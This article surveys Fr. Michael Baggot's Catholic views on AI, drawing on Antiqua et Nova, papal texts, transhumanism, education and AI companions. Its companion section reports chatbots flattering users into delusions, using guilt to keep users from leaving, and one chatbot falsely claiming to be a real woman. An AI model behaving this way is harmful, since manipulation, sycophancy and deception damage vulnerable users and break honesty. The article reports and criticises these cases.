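# Fr. Michael Baggot on artificial intelligence, human dignity and Church teaching

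## Michael Baggot and the Church documents he draws on

Fr. Michael Baggot is an American Catholic priest and bioethicist in Rome who writes and lectures on what the Catholic Church teaches about artificial intelligence. He is Associate Professor of Bioethics at the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum, a university run by his religious congregation, the Legionaries of Christ, and Invited Professor of Theology at the Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas (the Angelicum). According to the Catholic Information Center's *Fr. Michael Baggot*, he also holds a research post at the UNESCO Chair in Bioethics and Human Rights and sits on the scholarly advisory board of Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot that answers questions from Church documents. These posts are academic and advisory, so when Baggot comments on a Church document he speaks as a scholar and a priest, not for the Vatican.

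Most of the documents are recent. In 2020 a Vatican academy signed a voluntary statement of AI principles alongside Microsoft and IBM, and by 2026 a pope had devoted an encyclical, a teaching letter to the whole Church, to AI. Baggot came to these texts from the study of transhumanism, the movement to radically enhance human abilities and lifespan through technology.

### From transhumanism to AI

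Baggot grew up as an agnostic in Winchester, Virginia, and became a Catholic as a young man. He studied philosophy at Christendom College in Virginia until 2007 and later trained for the priesthood in Rome. For his doctorate at Regina Apostolorum, completed in 2021, he used the thought of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who joined Aristotle's philosophy to Christian doctrine, to assess the "Oxford transhumanists". In the dissertation's subtitle, he credits the movement with "Admirable Aspirations" and faults its "Lamentable Limitations". The dissertation won the university's academic excellence award in 2022, according to the Angelicum's profile of him.

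He gave a spoken version of that assessment in *Michael Baggot on Superintelligence and Transhumanism from a Catholic Perspective*, a podcast interview released on 24 January 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Baggot says transhumanists want to take over from evolution and use technology to improve the body, the mind, the emotions, the lifespan and perhaps even moral character. He does not object to better health, and he points to the Church's own large healthcare system. He disagrees with some transhumanists' hope for a "post-human" state, in which a person lives on as data in a computer, without a body. Christians, he says, hope instead for a resurrection in which the soul rejoins a healed and glorified body.

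He also thinks that transhumanists retell Christian stories in technical language. He cites the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who lost her Protestant faith and found a new sense of purpose in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. She later recognised the technological "singularity" it promised as the apocalypse she had grown up with. The likeness is evidence against seeing transhumanism as a purely rational alternative to religion, but it does not show whether anyone can copy a mind into a computer. Baggot says he does not want to dismiss the movement as an empty philosophy.

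AI first enters the titles of his talks in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, at least in the list in the Pontifical Athenaeum Regina Apostolorum's *Curriculum vitae docenti*. The step from transhumanism was a short one. People who argue about technology, he told the Future of Life Institute, usually turn out to disagree less about the technology than about "the view of the person" behind its use. His diagnosis is that people have begun to treat machines as human because they had already learned to treat humans as machines. His main talks and writings on the two subjects are these:

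| Date | Work | Place or publisher |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Enhancement Fit for Humanity* (chief editor) | Routledge |
| 28 June 2023 | "La búsqueda del sentido y la felicidad en la época de la IA" ("The search for meaning and happiness in the age of AI") | Universidad Francisco de Vitoria, Madrid |
| 18 April 2024 | "AI: Challenges and Opportunities for the Church" | Pontifical Oriental Institute, Rome |
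| Summer 2024 | "The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology" | *Nova et Vetera* |
| 26 September 2024 | "Transhumanism, AI, and Human Flourishing" | University of Notre Dame |
| 24 October 2024 | "Why the Catholic Church needs to be a leader on AI" | Builders AI Forum, Vatican City |
| 2026 | Chapter on the virtuous use of AI in health care, for the book *Emerging Issues in Catholic Bioethics* | Springer |

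Baggot's CV misprints the year of the Builders AI Forum keynote as 2025. The forum was called Builders AI Forum 2024, and in the January 2025 interview he said it had taken place a few months earlier.

In the April 2024 keynote, Baggot asked Catholics to keep in mind human sin, and so the ways people misuse technology, but also to have "confidence in grace", according to Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* (2024). At Notre Dame that September, he began with an AI-generated picture of Pope Francis in an enormous white coat. The students recognised the pope at once but did not notice that his glasses melted into his skin and his cross hung free of its chain. Baggot then discussed medicine, chatbots that act as lovers, and transhumanism, according to the Irish Rover's *Priest-Bioethicist Gives Talk on "AI, Transhumanism, and Human Flourishing"* (2024). These chatbots have since become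 a separate subject for him. He spoke about them in September 2025 at a conference on the ethics of AI organised by St. Mary's University, Twickenham, which prompted Catholic News Agency's *AI companions pose risks of isolation, psychosis, priest warns*.

### Rerum Novarum and the basic concepts

In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, Baggot compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, to which Pope Leo XIII responded in 1891 with the encyclical *Rerum Novarum* ("On new things"). Leo XIII defended private property against the socialists and insisted, against many employers, on a just wage and workers' right to form associations. In Baggot's summary, the Church did not tell people to stay on their farms and destroy the factories, but neither did it approve of whatever made money. He mentioned, with evident sympathy, the view that the Church's social doctrine is in many ways its doctrine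 about technology.

Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of teaching on work, economy and politics, is usually dated from *Rerum Novarum*. Its first principle is human dignity, the worth that every person has by being human, regardless of ability or weakness. The common good means the conditions in a society that allow people, singly and in groups, to flourish. Solidarity is a settled commitment to that good, beyond mere sympathy, because people depend on one another and are responsible for one another. Subsidiarity limits what large institutions may take over. A state, for example, should leave to families, towns and associations what they can do for themselves and help them where they cannot.

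The social principles rest partly on body-soul unity, the view held by Catholic thinkers that a person is one composite of body and soul, not a mind using a body. Philosophers call this hylomorphism, from the Greek words for matter and form, and it goes back to Aristotle by way of Aquinas. Baggot returned to it several times in the interview. He said that humans differ from other animals but are still animals, and have no cause to be ashamed of it.

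### How much authority the documents carry

Catholics do not owe every Vatican text the same assent. The bishops at the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s taught that the faithful should give a pope's ordinary teaching a religious submission of mind and will, even where he claims no infallibility. They added that the faithful can tell how much weight he intends from the kind of document he chooses, how often he repeats a doctrine and how he words it.

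By that measure, the 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* ranks highest among the texts on AI. Two Vatican departments issued the note *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025 with Francis's approval. Francis's messages and speeches are his own words, but he wrote them for particular occasions, and there is no exact rule for ranking a papal speech against a note that a pope has approved.

The Rome Call for AI Ethics belongs at the bottom of the ranking, or perhaps outside it, because it is a voluntary pledge. Catta's survey of the Vatican's texts, *The Revolution of AI*, includes it among the documents of the Church's social teaching. That is fair to the Vatican academy that promoted it, but Microsoft also signed the pledge, and hardly anyone would consider the company a source of Catholic doctrine. Catta remarks that even the weightier texts up to 2025 offer "paths for reflection rather than issuing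 dogmatic judgments".

### The Rome Call

The first signatories of the Rome Call, on 28 February 2020, were the Pontifical Academy for Life (a Vatican body that studies bioethics), Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government's innovation ministry. The organisers avoided the name "Vatican Call" because they meant the text to belong to no denomination, according to *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

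The signatories ask for AI that serves every person and respects human dignity, and whose sole goal is not greater profit or the gradual replacement of people at work. They commit themselves to six principles, which appear in the Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The call*:

- Transparency: everyone must be able to understand AI systems.
- Inclusion: the systems must not discriminate against anyone, since every human being has equal dignity.
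- Accountability: someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does.
- Impartiality: the systems must not follow or create biases.
- Reliability: AI must be reliable.
- Security and privacy: the systems must be secure and respect the privacy of users.

The principles are so brief that they commit a company to rather little. The fifth only repeats its title, and none of the six includes a test that would let an outsider tell whether a signatory had kept it. Accountability is the most definite of them, and Francis and *Antiqua et Nova* both took up its demand that a human being answer for what a machine does.

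On 10 January 2023, representatives of the three Abrahamic religions signed the Rome Call in the Vatican, with Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah among the guests. Francis (2023), in *The life and future of a human being must not be left*, told them that nobody should entrust an asylum seeker's future to an algorithm, and he recommended the Rome Call as "a useful tool for a common dialogue". In July 2024, Buddhist, Hindu, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í representatives, among others, signed it at a conference in Hiroshima that drew people from eleven world religions. McLellan (2024), in *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*, reported that the Franciscan ethicist Paolo Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI there.

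Baggot's recorded comments centre on the later documents and not on the Rome Call.

### Francis and Leo XIV on AI

Francis set out his first extended thoughts on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He asked states to adopt a binding treaty regulating the development and use of AI. Much of the message, as Catta presents it, concerns war. Francis wrote that soldiers who fight by remote control feel less of the devastation they cause and less responsibility for it. He argued that human beings must keep meaningful oversight of weapons because a weapon can never be a morally responsible subject. He also feared that terrorists would get hold of such weapons. His second message, for the World Day of Social Communications, followed on 24 January. According to Catholic News Service's summary of the two messages, he acknowledged that AI can help overcome ignorance and warned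 that it can confine people to echo chambers.

On 14 June 2024, Pope Francis became the first pope to address the G7. He told the leaders that a knife stays under the control of the person who holds it, whereas an AI system can adapt to its task and make choices independently of that person. He added that "no innovation is neutral", because every technology lets some people do things and prevents others from doing them. On his view, the design of a tool already distributes power, whether people use the tool well or badly. He ended by defending politics, which he thought necessary to govern the technology. A month later, in his message to the Hiroshima conference, he wrote that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being" and asked the religious leaders to press for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

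When an interviewer at the Future of Life Institute asked Baggot what people should never hand over to AI, he named lethal autonomous weapons first and cited Francis on the need to keep human beings in the decision.

The Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence, on 28 January 2025. Pope Francis died that April.

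On 10 May 2025, within two days of his election, Francis's successor Leo XIV (2025) told the cardinals in *Meeting with the College of Cardinals* that he had taken his name for several reasons, but mainly because of Leo XIII and *Rerum Novarum*. He said the Church now offers its social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that challenge "human dignity, justice and labour". Baggot had made the same comparison in the January interview. This is not evidence that either man influenced the other, because any Catholic who looks for a precedent in the Church's dealings with new technology will quickly come to *Rerum Novarum*. Francis had approached AI chiefly through peace and communication, and Leo XIV's choice of name changed the emphasis by putting work beside them.

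Catholics then waited a year for an encyclical on AI. In January 2026, Baggot said in The Catholic Register's *Catholic Church's guidance can be useful for AI* (2026) that he hoped the pope would use it to address "artificial intimacy", his term for technology that simulates close personal relationships, and to urge governments and companies to protect minors, the elderly and neurodivergent people from exploitation. He also thought the pope could speak of the promise of AI in health care and education. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*. Its subject is safeguarding the human person in the time of AI.

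## Antiqua et Nova: how human and artificial intelligence differ

At a 2026 webinar on *Magnifica Humanitas*, a theologian asked Baggot whether an AI that takes part in moral reasoning could reflect human dignity, even by analogy. Baggot drew on the older Vatican note, *Antiqua et Nova*, and recommended thinking of AI as a product of human intelligence and not simply as an artificial version of it, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*.

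He was paraphrasing paragraph 35 of the Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova*, which concludes its comparison of human and artificial intelligence. Bishop Paul Tighe, one of the signatories, hoped the note would contribute to a debate and did not regard it as the final word on AI, according to Catholic Outlook's *Bishop Tighe*.

### The argument of the note

The departments start with how computer scientists use the word "intelligence". John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI as a field of research, wanted machines to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human (paragraph 7). Alan Turing's test also measures only behaviour, and a machine passes if a person cannot tell it from a human. In paragraph 11, the departments object that such a test covers only certain intellectual tasks and does not assess how the machine arrives at its answers.

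Antiqua et Nova describes human intelligence as a faculty of the whole person (paragraph 10). It concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, "but not the ability to think" (paragraph 12). According to a footnote, people may speak of machines thinking if they mean calculation and not critical thought.

Antiqua et Nova describes human intelligence in paragraphs 13 to 29. It takes from Aquinas the distinction between intellect, the direct grasp of a truth, and reason, the step-by-step movement towards a judgement. Someone who sees at once that a whole is larger than its part is using intellect, while someone who works through a long proof also needs reason. Both belong to a person who also loves, chooses and desires, and whose spirit does not normally know anything without the body (paragraph 17). People learn with and through others (paragraph 18), and they want to know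 why things are as they are, even when the knowledge is of no use to them (paragraph 21). The document's examples of intelligence include an artisan who sees a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right word to say (paragraph 27).

Travagnin (2026), in *An Asian Reading of "Antiqua et Nova"*, finds parallels in Buddhist and Confucian thought to the document's emphasis on intelligence and relationships. The agreement is limited, since most Buddhists deny that there is a lasting soul.

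The departments contrast AI systems, which train on large datasets that include records of human experience, with people, who grow up in a body and among other people (paragraph 31). They think no device working only with data can match what a person can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset (paragraph 33). They also warn that anyone who equates human intelligence with AI may begin to value people for the work they can do (paragraph 34). They therefore conclude that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it (paragraph 35).

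The departments mix two kinds of claim. In paragraph 32, they write that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships, which leaves open the possibility that a future machine could. But in a footnote to paragraph 10, they rule this out, claiming that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent would still be merely functional. No experiment could count against that second claim, because it concerns what intelligence is, not what machines will be able to do.

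Calling AI a "product" of human intelligence does not prove much by itself either, since people might in principle make something that was also intelligent in its own right. The departments can rule this out only because they have already decided that intelligence, in the full sense, belongs to persons.

### Baggot on thinking and learning with AI

At the webinar, Baggot also called AI an extension of human creativity and ingenuity. Cardinal Michael Czerny had similarly called it one of the great accomplishments of human ingenuity when Leo XIV presented the encyclical (Czerny, 2026, *Address by His Eminence Cardinal Michael Czerny*). Baggot draws a practical rule from the idea, that people should use AI to amplify their own work rather than to avoid doing it. The advice is sensible but does not quite answer the theologian's question about moral reasoning. The note's blunter answer, in paragraph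 39, is that only the human being is a moral agent.

Baggot uses AI as an "adversarial thought partner" to look for weaknesses in his drafts and perspectives he has neglected, and he invites his students to do the same. He does not ask it to write for him. In his 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said he also uses AI to spark ideas for talks and syllabuses, which he then reworks.

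This practice fits rather well with a criticism of the note by Filipović, a Catholic ethicist in Vienna. In *Antiqua et nova*, a 2025 commentary named after the document, he praises the departments for their broad view of the person. But he thinks that in separating the human from the technical, they overlook that people only ever approach truth with the help of technologies and other tools. If so, a relationship with a machine can also help someone to understand. The departments could accept much of this, since they say in paragraph 2 that any account of being human must include our technological abilities. Filipović's point still matters, because a writer who tests every draft against a model no longer thinks in quite the same way as one who does not.

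Baggot's main argument about education is that the process matters more than the product. "We write to learn", he told the Future of Life Institute. A student who outlines a paper, looks at different views, forms a thesis and revises it gains something that the finished paper does not contain. He thinks schools had lost sight of this before AI because they concentrated on term papers and standardised tests. Machines can now produce both, so teachers have to ask what purpose the work serves.

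Baggot wants universities to return to seminars and Oxford-style tutorials. Students could study with AI beforehand, then meet in small groups where they would have to state an argument and answer objections on the spot. His model is John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century cardinal, who drew up reading lists for individual students and accompanied them outside the classroom. Baggot contrasts this with charging students hundreds of thousands of dollars to sit in crowded halls while a professor reads from notes.

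He would also like academics to publish only when they have something to contribute, perhaps one book every five or even twenty years. He fears that universities will instead demand more and more articles, with AI both writing and reviewing them.

The proposal's weak point is its cost. Tutorials need many more teachers per student than lectures do, and Baggot did not tell the webinar how universities would pay for them. The departments favour AI within an existing teacher-student relationship and see particular value in it where educational resources are scarce (paragraph 80), but those places are the least able to afford tutorials.

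In an interview with The Catholic Register (2026), Baggot recalled a warning by St. John of the Cross, the sixteenth-century mystic, about people who read many spiritual books and mistake their learning for virtue. Chatbots make it easier to collect information in this way, but people did so before chatbots existed, and Baggot does not blame AI for every failure to learn.

### Connective labour

Baggot thinks that meaningful work will increasingly consist of what the sociologist Allison Pugh calls connective labour, in which one person sees another and helps that person to feel seen. In a radio interview of 2 June 2026, On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI*, he gave good nurses, doctors and professors as examples and said that such work "will never be automated away". He also insisted that it is good for the people who do it. Hearing a good confession moves him to greater humility,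 and as a professor he takes joy in seeing students thrive and feels challenged to grow himself.

This is open to doubt as a prediction. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked Baggot whether he meant that AI would never be able to replace people in such roles or that it should not, he replied that systems would keep getting better at imitating friends, assistants and moral guides. He said they would still have no inner life, so there could be no mutual exchange with them.

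That makes the claim true almost by definition, since nothing a machine does can count as connective labour if connective labour requires two people. But a hospital can still replace a nurse with a machine that has no inner life, provided the machine is cheaper and the patients put up with it. The Vatican departments evidently believe this could happen, since they warn in paragraph 73 against leaving patients to interact with a machine instead of a human being.

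Customers' preferences give Baggot better evidence. He told the Future of Life Institute that he goes back to certain restaurants in Rome partly because he knows the people who serve him, asks after their families and prays for them. Some people will probably keep paying for such human company, but that doesn't mean everyone who needs a nurse will get one.

Baggot's judgement that machines *should* not replace people in this work does not depend on the prediction and, if anything, matters more if the prediction is wrong. He argues partly from the good of the person receiving care, who gets the free attention of someone equally vulnerable, and partly from the good of the worker. He does not object to automating dangerous jobs or drudgery, and he welcomes more leisure if people learn to use it well. But he says it would be degrading to deprive people of the chance to use their talents for others,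 even if everyone's economic needs were met. The departments likewise call work a means of personal growth (paragraph 69) and want AI to assist human judgement, not replace it (paragraph 70).

The argument cannot rest on the benefit to the worker alone. If a machine diagnosed an illness more accurately than a doctor, a hospital would wrong its patients by ignoring the machine for the sake of the doctor's character. Baggot avoids this difficulty by dividing the work, so that AI can improve the diagnosis while a doctor or nurse accompanies the patient.

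What he should recommend is less clear when the choice is between a machine and nobody. The departments welcome AI that brings care to isolated people (paragraph 72), and it would be odd to refuse it to them because a nurse would be better. Much care work also falls short of Baggot's description. A nurse with too many patients has little time to see any of them, and the departments complain in paragraph 67 that AI often forces workers to keep pace with machines. An employer could therefore destroy what Baggot values in nursing without replacing any nurses.

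### Worth without performance

Kim Daniels, who moderated the webinar, asked Baggot what follows if a person's worth does not depend on achievement, at a time when AI systems will outperform many people at their jobs. He replied with the "consoling message" that people do not earn this worth and so cannot lose it, even in the worst situations. He applied the point to embryo screening, end-of-life decisions, and people whom employers, lenders or courts judge by their past.

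In paragraph 34, the departments hold that human dignity comes from creation in the image of God and remains intact in all circumstances. If worth depended on skills, an unborn child, an unconscious patient or a suffering old person would have less than a healthy adult. It follows from their view that a machine cannot diminish anyone's worth by outperforming them, or acquire human dignity by performing well.

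Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 13 that the capacity for abstract knowledge sets human beings apart from animals. In the Catholic view, this does not make more intelligent people or machines more special, because rationality belongs to human nature, whether a given person exercises it well or poorly (paragraph 15). A patient in a coma is still the kind of being that reasons. Someone who does not believe in natures of this sort will need another basis for equal worth, such as the human rights tradition, which the document calls a point of convergence.

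Baggot's reply to transhumanists starts from the same view of weakness. The On Point interviewer suggested that people in the technology industry also seek the common good, since they want to eradicate disease and help everyone fulfil their desires more easily. Baggot did not object to better medicine or longer lives. He faulted transhumanists for "settling for too little" rather than for seeking too much. They want more of this life, according to an ideal of the strong, the fit and the smart. Christianity offers everyone a different kind of life, the life of grace, including people who cannot pay for brain implants or to have their bodies frozen.

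Baggot likes to use the transhumanists' own word against them. *The Daring and Disappointing Dreams of Transhumanism's Secular Eschatology* (Baggot, 2024) traces "transhuman" to an 1814 English translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes the joy of risen life. At Notre Dame in 2024, he said that the saints go beyond the human without negating their humanity, according to the Irish Rover.

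A secular transhumanist has little reason to accept this reply, because "too little" is a fair criticism only if grace is real, and Baggot does not try to prove that it is. His article also makes an argument that depends less on faith. He writes that because human actions express a bodily nature, uploading a personality to a computer would produce a replica of the dead person, not immortality. A transhumanist could still object that a person survives wherever their memories and character continue, but that dispute would concern personal identity rather than God.

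In *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology*, the transhumanist Cannon (2024) complains that Baggot criticises one part of the movement as though it were the whole and almost completely ignores Mormon and Christian transhumanists. The complaint has some merit, although Baggot does call the movement "largely" secular. Cannon also argues that one can revere the body and still favour mind uploading. He enthusiastically shares Baggot's belief that human beings are meant to become like God, but the two disagree about whether technology can play a part in this.

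### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, went unproved for more than 160 years. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

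Parts of *Antiqua et Nova* now look dated. It states in paragraph 8 that most AI systems rely on statistical inference rather than logical deduction. Claude may well work by statistical inference internally, but it produced a deduction. Paragraph 33 mentions that human intelligence is capable of surprising insights, and it is hard to believe that this proof contains none. According to the footnote to paragraph 12, machines are capable only of "calculative thinking", which seems a poor name for work that so many mathematicians had failed to do.

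The claim that AI cannot think can still be defended only if it never depended on what AI can produce. A computer can confirm that each line of a proof follows from the others without anyone understanding why the theorem is true, so the proof does not settle whether Claude grasps a truth in the way Aquinas meant by "intellect". But Catholics who want an example of something machines cannot do should no longer look for it in mathematics.

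People built Claude and trained it on human writing, and Alpöge guided its approach, so "product of human intelligence" still describes where Claude came from. The phrase is less helpful for describing who found the proof, since by Alpöge's account the human had fallen behind.

Baggot's view of education holds up well. A student who struggles through a proof learns something, even if Claude could have written it in a minute. Baggot's view of dignity is also unaffected. If worth does not depend on performance, the November proof did not lessen any mathematician's worth. The proof is also not evidence about whether a machine can be a friend or have a conscience.

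### Functionalism and emergence

Functionalist philosophers reject the view that thinking involves something more than performance, as Antiqua et Nova holds. They define a mental state by the role it plays in a system. Pain, for example, is the state that injury produces and that makes a creature try to get away. On this view, it does not matter what the system is made of, so a computer with the right internal organisation would really think.

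A functionalist could fairly complain that the departments use the word loosely. In the footnote to paragraph 10, functionalism is a theory of the mind, but in paragraph 34 it means valuing people for the work they can perform. One can accept the theory and still believe everyone has equal worth. The departments' criticism of the Turing test also does not apply to most functionalists, who care about a system's internal organisation as well as its answers. Saying that an apparently intelligent machine would "remain functional" would not persuade them either, since they believe the same of human beings.

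The best Catholic reply is about meaning. In a footnote to paragraph 22, the departments write that understanding a message means going beyond its material structure, such as computer code, and that this fully requires a personal subject. Baggot points to knowledge of universals, such as the concept of a triangle, which covers every triangle on paper, whatever its size. He takes such abstract understanding, along with free will, as a sign that human beings have spiritual capacities. If he is right, no arrangement of physical parts is enough for understanding.

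Functionalists will answer that brains have physical parts too, and that nobody has shown that they need a soul to form concepts. The dispute depends on whether the intellect is immaterial. The departments take its immateriality from the Catholic tradition without arguing for it at length, so their reply shows that the Catholic view is coherent but will persuade few functionalists.

Mark Graves, a computer scientist with a theology degree, criticises the note in AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence*. He agrees that behaving intelligently differs from being intelligent, but he thinks the departments treat AI as a tool when it is an emergent phenomenon, one that develops new properties, including forms of agency, as its parts interact. AI has a body of a sort in its hardware and software, and more obviously in robots and self-driving cars. He argues that this kind of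 embodiment may matter morally if intelligence and agency emerge from embodied systems. He wants the Church to help guide AI's moral development, not only list what AI should not do.

A Catholic can reply that a computer is not a body in the relevant sense. In paragraph 16, the departments say that spirit and matter form a single nature, and Claude has no such tie to the machines that run it. Engineers can move the same model to another data centre, whereas nobody can move a human being to another body. As for moral guidance, developers can train a system to behave well without supposing that it has a conscience. In paragraphs 41 and 42, the departments already ask them to examine the view of the person they build into it.

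This is a better reply to Graves's point about moral agency than to his point about tools. Antiqua et Nova calls AI "a tool, not a person" (paragraph 59), but it also says that AI can find solutions its programmers did not foresee (paragraph 3) and that people may lose some of their control over it (paragraph 45). Neither is true of a hammer. Catholics could stop calling AI a tool without granting that it is a moral agent. A guard dog also does things its owner did not expect, and the owner is still responsible if it bites someone.

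## AI companions and Magisterium AI: what a chatbot should be built to do

Baggot warns against AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. He sits on the advisory board of Magisterium AI, a Catholic chatbot, so he is an interested party when he recommends religious chatbots. He has also appeared with Magisterium AI's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, at events in Edmonton and Rome. These ties don't affect whether his criticism of companions is sound, but his praise of Magisterium AI needs checking against other people's findings.

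### Why people turn to companions

Baggot states his view most fully in *The Quest for Connection in AI Companions* (2025), a journal article that grew out of his keynote in Edinburgh that September. He opens with a warning from Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion app Replika, that AI companions may be the most dangerous technology humans have ever made. He thinks companions appeal to people because intimacy with them seems safe. They are available at any hour and never take offence, whereas other people can reject an offer of affection or betray it years later.

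Many people have at least tried AI companionship. In his short essay *AI Companions*, Baggot cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which more than 70% of American teenagers had experimented with it and over half used it monthly. According to the Wheatley Institute, about one in five young American adults experiment with it, and a University of Michigan study found that about 12% of Americans over fifty seek social connection from AI. These figures don't show how many users are only curious and how many have become attached.

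Baggot thinks artificial intimacy lacks reciprocity. A chatbot can imitate friendship, but it needs nothing from the user and gives nothing up. He also thinks that people who spend hours with a partner that has no needs may become worse at noticing the needs of others, and may start to expect instant reassurance from their friends. Choosing a more argumentative companion does not help much, in his view, because the user still controls it.

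He also describes how a chatbot can feed a delusion. A user mentions a half-serious idea and the chatbot praises it, then praises it again when the user expresses doubt. If relatives point out the flaw, the user may give up the idea, or may decide that the relatives are envious and only the chatbot understands. Baggot traces this flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, to training, because users give better ratings to answers that agree with them and developers train the systems on those ratings. He does not blame AI alone, because users bring earlier troubles to it.

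He relies on news reports for the worst harms. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after a romantic role-play with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued the company. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for homework and later confided suicidal thoughts to it. An elderly man died after falling while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was a real woman. These cases justify demanding better safeguards, but they don't show how common such harm is.

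### Benefits and controlled studies

Baggot concedes that AI companions can relieve loneliness for a while, give neurodivergent people and trauma victims a low-risk place to practise difficult conversations, and help people who cannot afford a therapist. He wants a friend or professional alongside to correct the companion's bad advice. He therefore accepts that people with good friends are the most likely to benefit, while lonely people, who have the most reason to want a companion, run the greatest risk.

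His source for the short-term relief is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), by De Freitas and colleagues. In one of their experiments, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Throughout another experiment, which lasted a week, participants felt less lonely after using the companion. Baggot understates these results by calling them "at least some relief", although one conversation with a person in an experiment is a low standard for human company.

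He cites Fang and colleagues' *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) on longer use. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text or voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less with others. But the researchers did not randomly assign how much people used it, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether using none would have been better.

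A trial that Baggot does not cite comes closer to answering that question. In 2025, the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant difference between the groups in social health or relationships. Ten minutes a day is far less than the immersion that worries Baggot, but the result counts against the idea that any regular use weakens friendships.

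The most encouraging result for chatbots concerns depression, not loneliness. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half on average among the depressed participants who used it, much more than among those on a waiting list. Researchers had built Therabot for treatment and supervised its conversations, much as Baggot recommends, but the trial had no unsupervised group, so the effect of the supervision is unknown.

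These trials fit Baggot's cautious claims better than his bold ones. He is right that more research is needed on long-term effects. But none of these trials establishes his claim that chatbots meant to deepen social connection "are often sources of greater social isolation".

### The affection economy

Social media companies compete for people's attention to sell it to advertisers. Baggot thinks AI companions turn this attention economy into an "affection economy", in which companies profit from emotional attachment. He told On Point that companies were gaining access to people's hearts as well as their minds. An attached user will tell a chatbot things they would never tell an advertiser. They may pay for a more expensive subscription or a more revealing picture, and may take a product recommendation as advice from a friend. Baggot fears that companies could sway votes in the same way.

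His best evidence is a second paper by De Freitas and colleagues, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined 1,200 farewells on the six most downloaded companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot answered the goodbye with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

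This strongly supports Baggot's complaint, because the experimenters controlled what the chatbot replied. But they also found that the same tactics made people more inclined to leave the app and speak badly of it, so a company that wants to keep its customers for years has some reason to let them say goodbye. Baggot offers no comparable evidence for the fear about votes.

### What Baggot wants designers to change

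Most of Baggot's design standards concern minors. A chatbot should not pretend to have a personal history, express feelings for the user or invite romance, since it can give useful information, even about mental health, without any of this. Developers should detect harmful conversations as they happen, interrupt them and direct the user to human help. He wants independent auditors to test whether companies comply, and users to have easy ways to report bad exchanges. He also wants data protection laws to treat what people tell a companion as sensitive.

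One of these standards conflicts with the benefits he grants. He says that feeling appreciated by a chatbot can give people the confidence to face social situations, but also that systems do not need social cues of understanding and interest, which may draw users in further. A shy person can hardly practise conversation with a chatbot that shows no interest in them. In the first De Freitas paper, feeling heard was an important reason companions reduced loneliness, so removing the cues might also make companions less effective at relieving it.

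For children, that drawback may be acceptable. For adults, the rule in Baggot's short essay is easier to defend. He asks companies not to deceive users about what they are talking to, or to create the false impression that a system cares about or loves them. A chatbot could follow that rule and still ask how someone's interview went.

### Treating AI as a god

Believers have traditionally held that God knows everything, is present everywhere and wishes them well. A chatbot can seem to have the same qualities because it answers any question at any hour and nearly always approves. Baggot reports that some users, especially after very long conversations, have come to believe that a divine force speaks through the chatbot, or that the chatbot has revealed that they are divine. He cites the psychiatrist Joe Pierre, who considers deification a risk factor for AI-associated psychosis.

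A milder and more common danger is that someone who would never call a chatbot a god may still let it settle a moral question because it seems wiser and more impartial than anyone they know. Baggot answers that these systems are finite and make mistakes. They learn from sources of very uneven quality, and because they rely on past patterns, they may fail to predict that a person will change.

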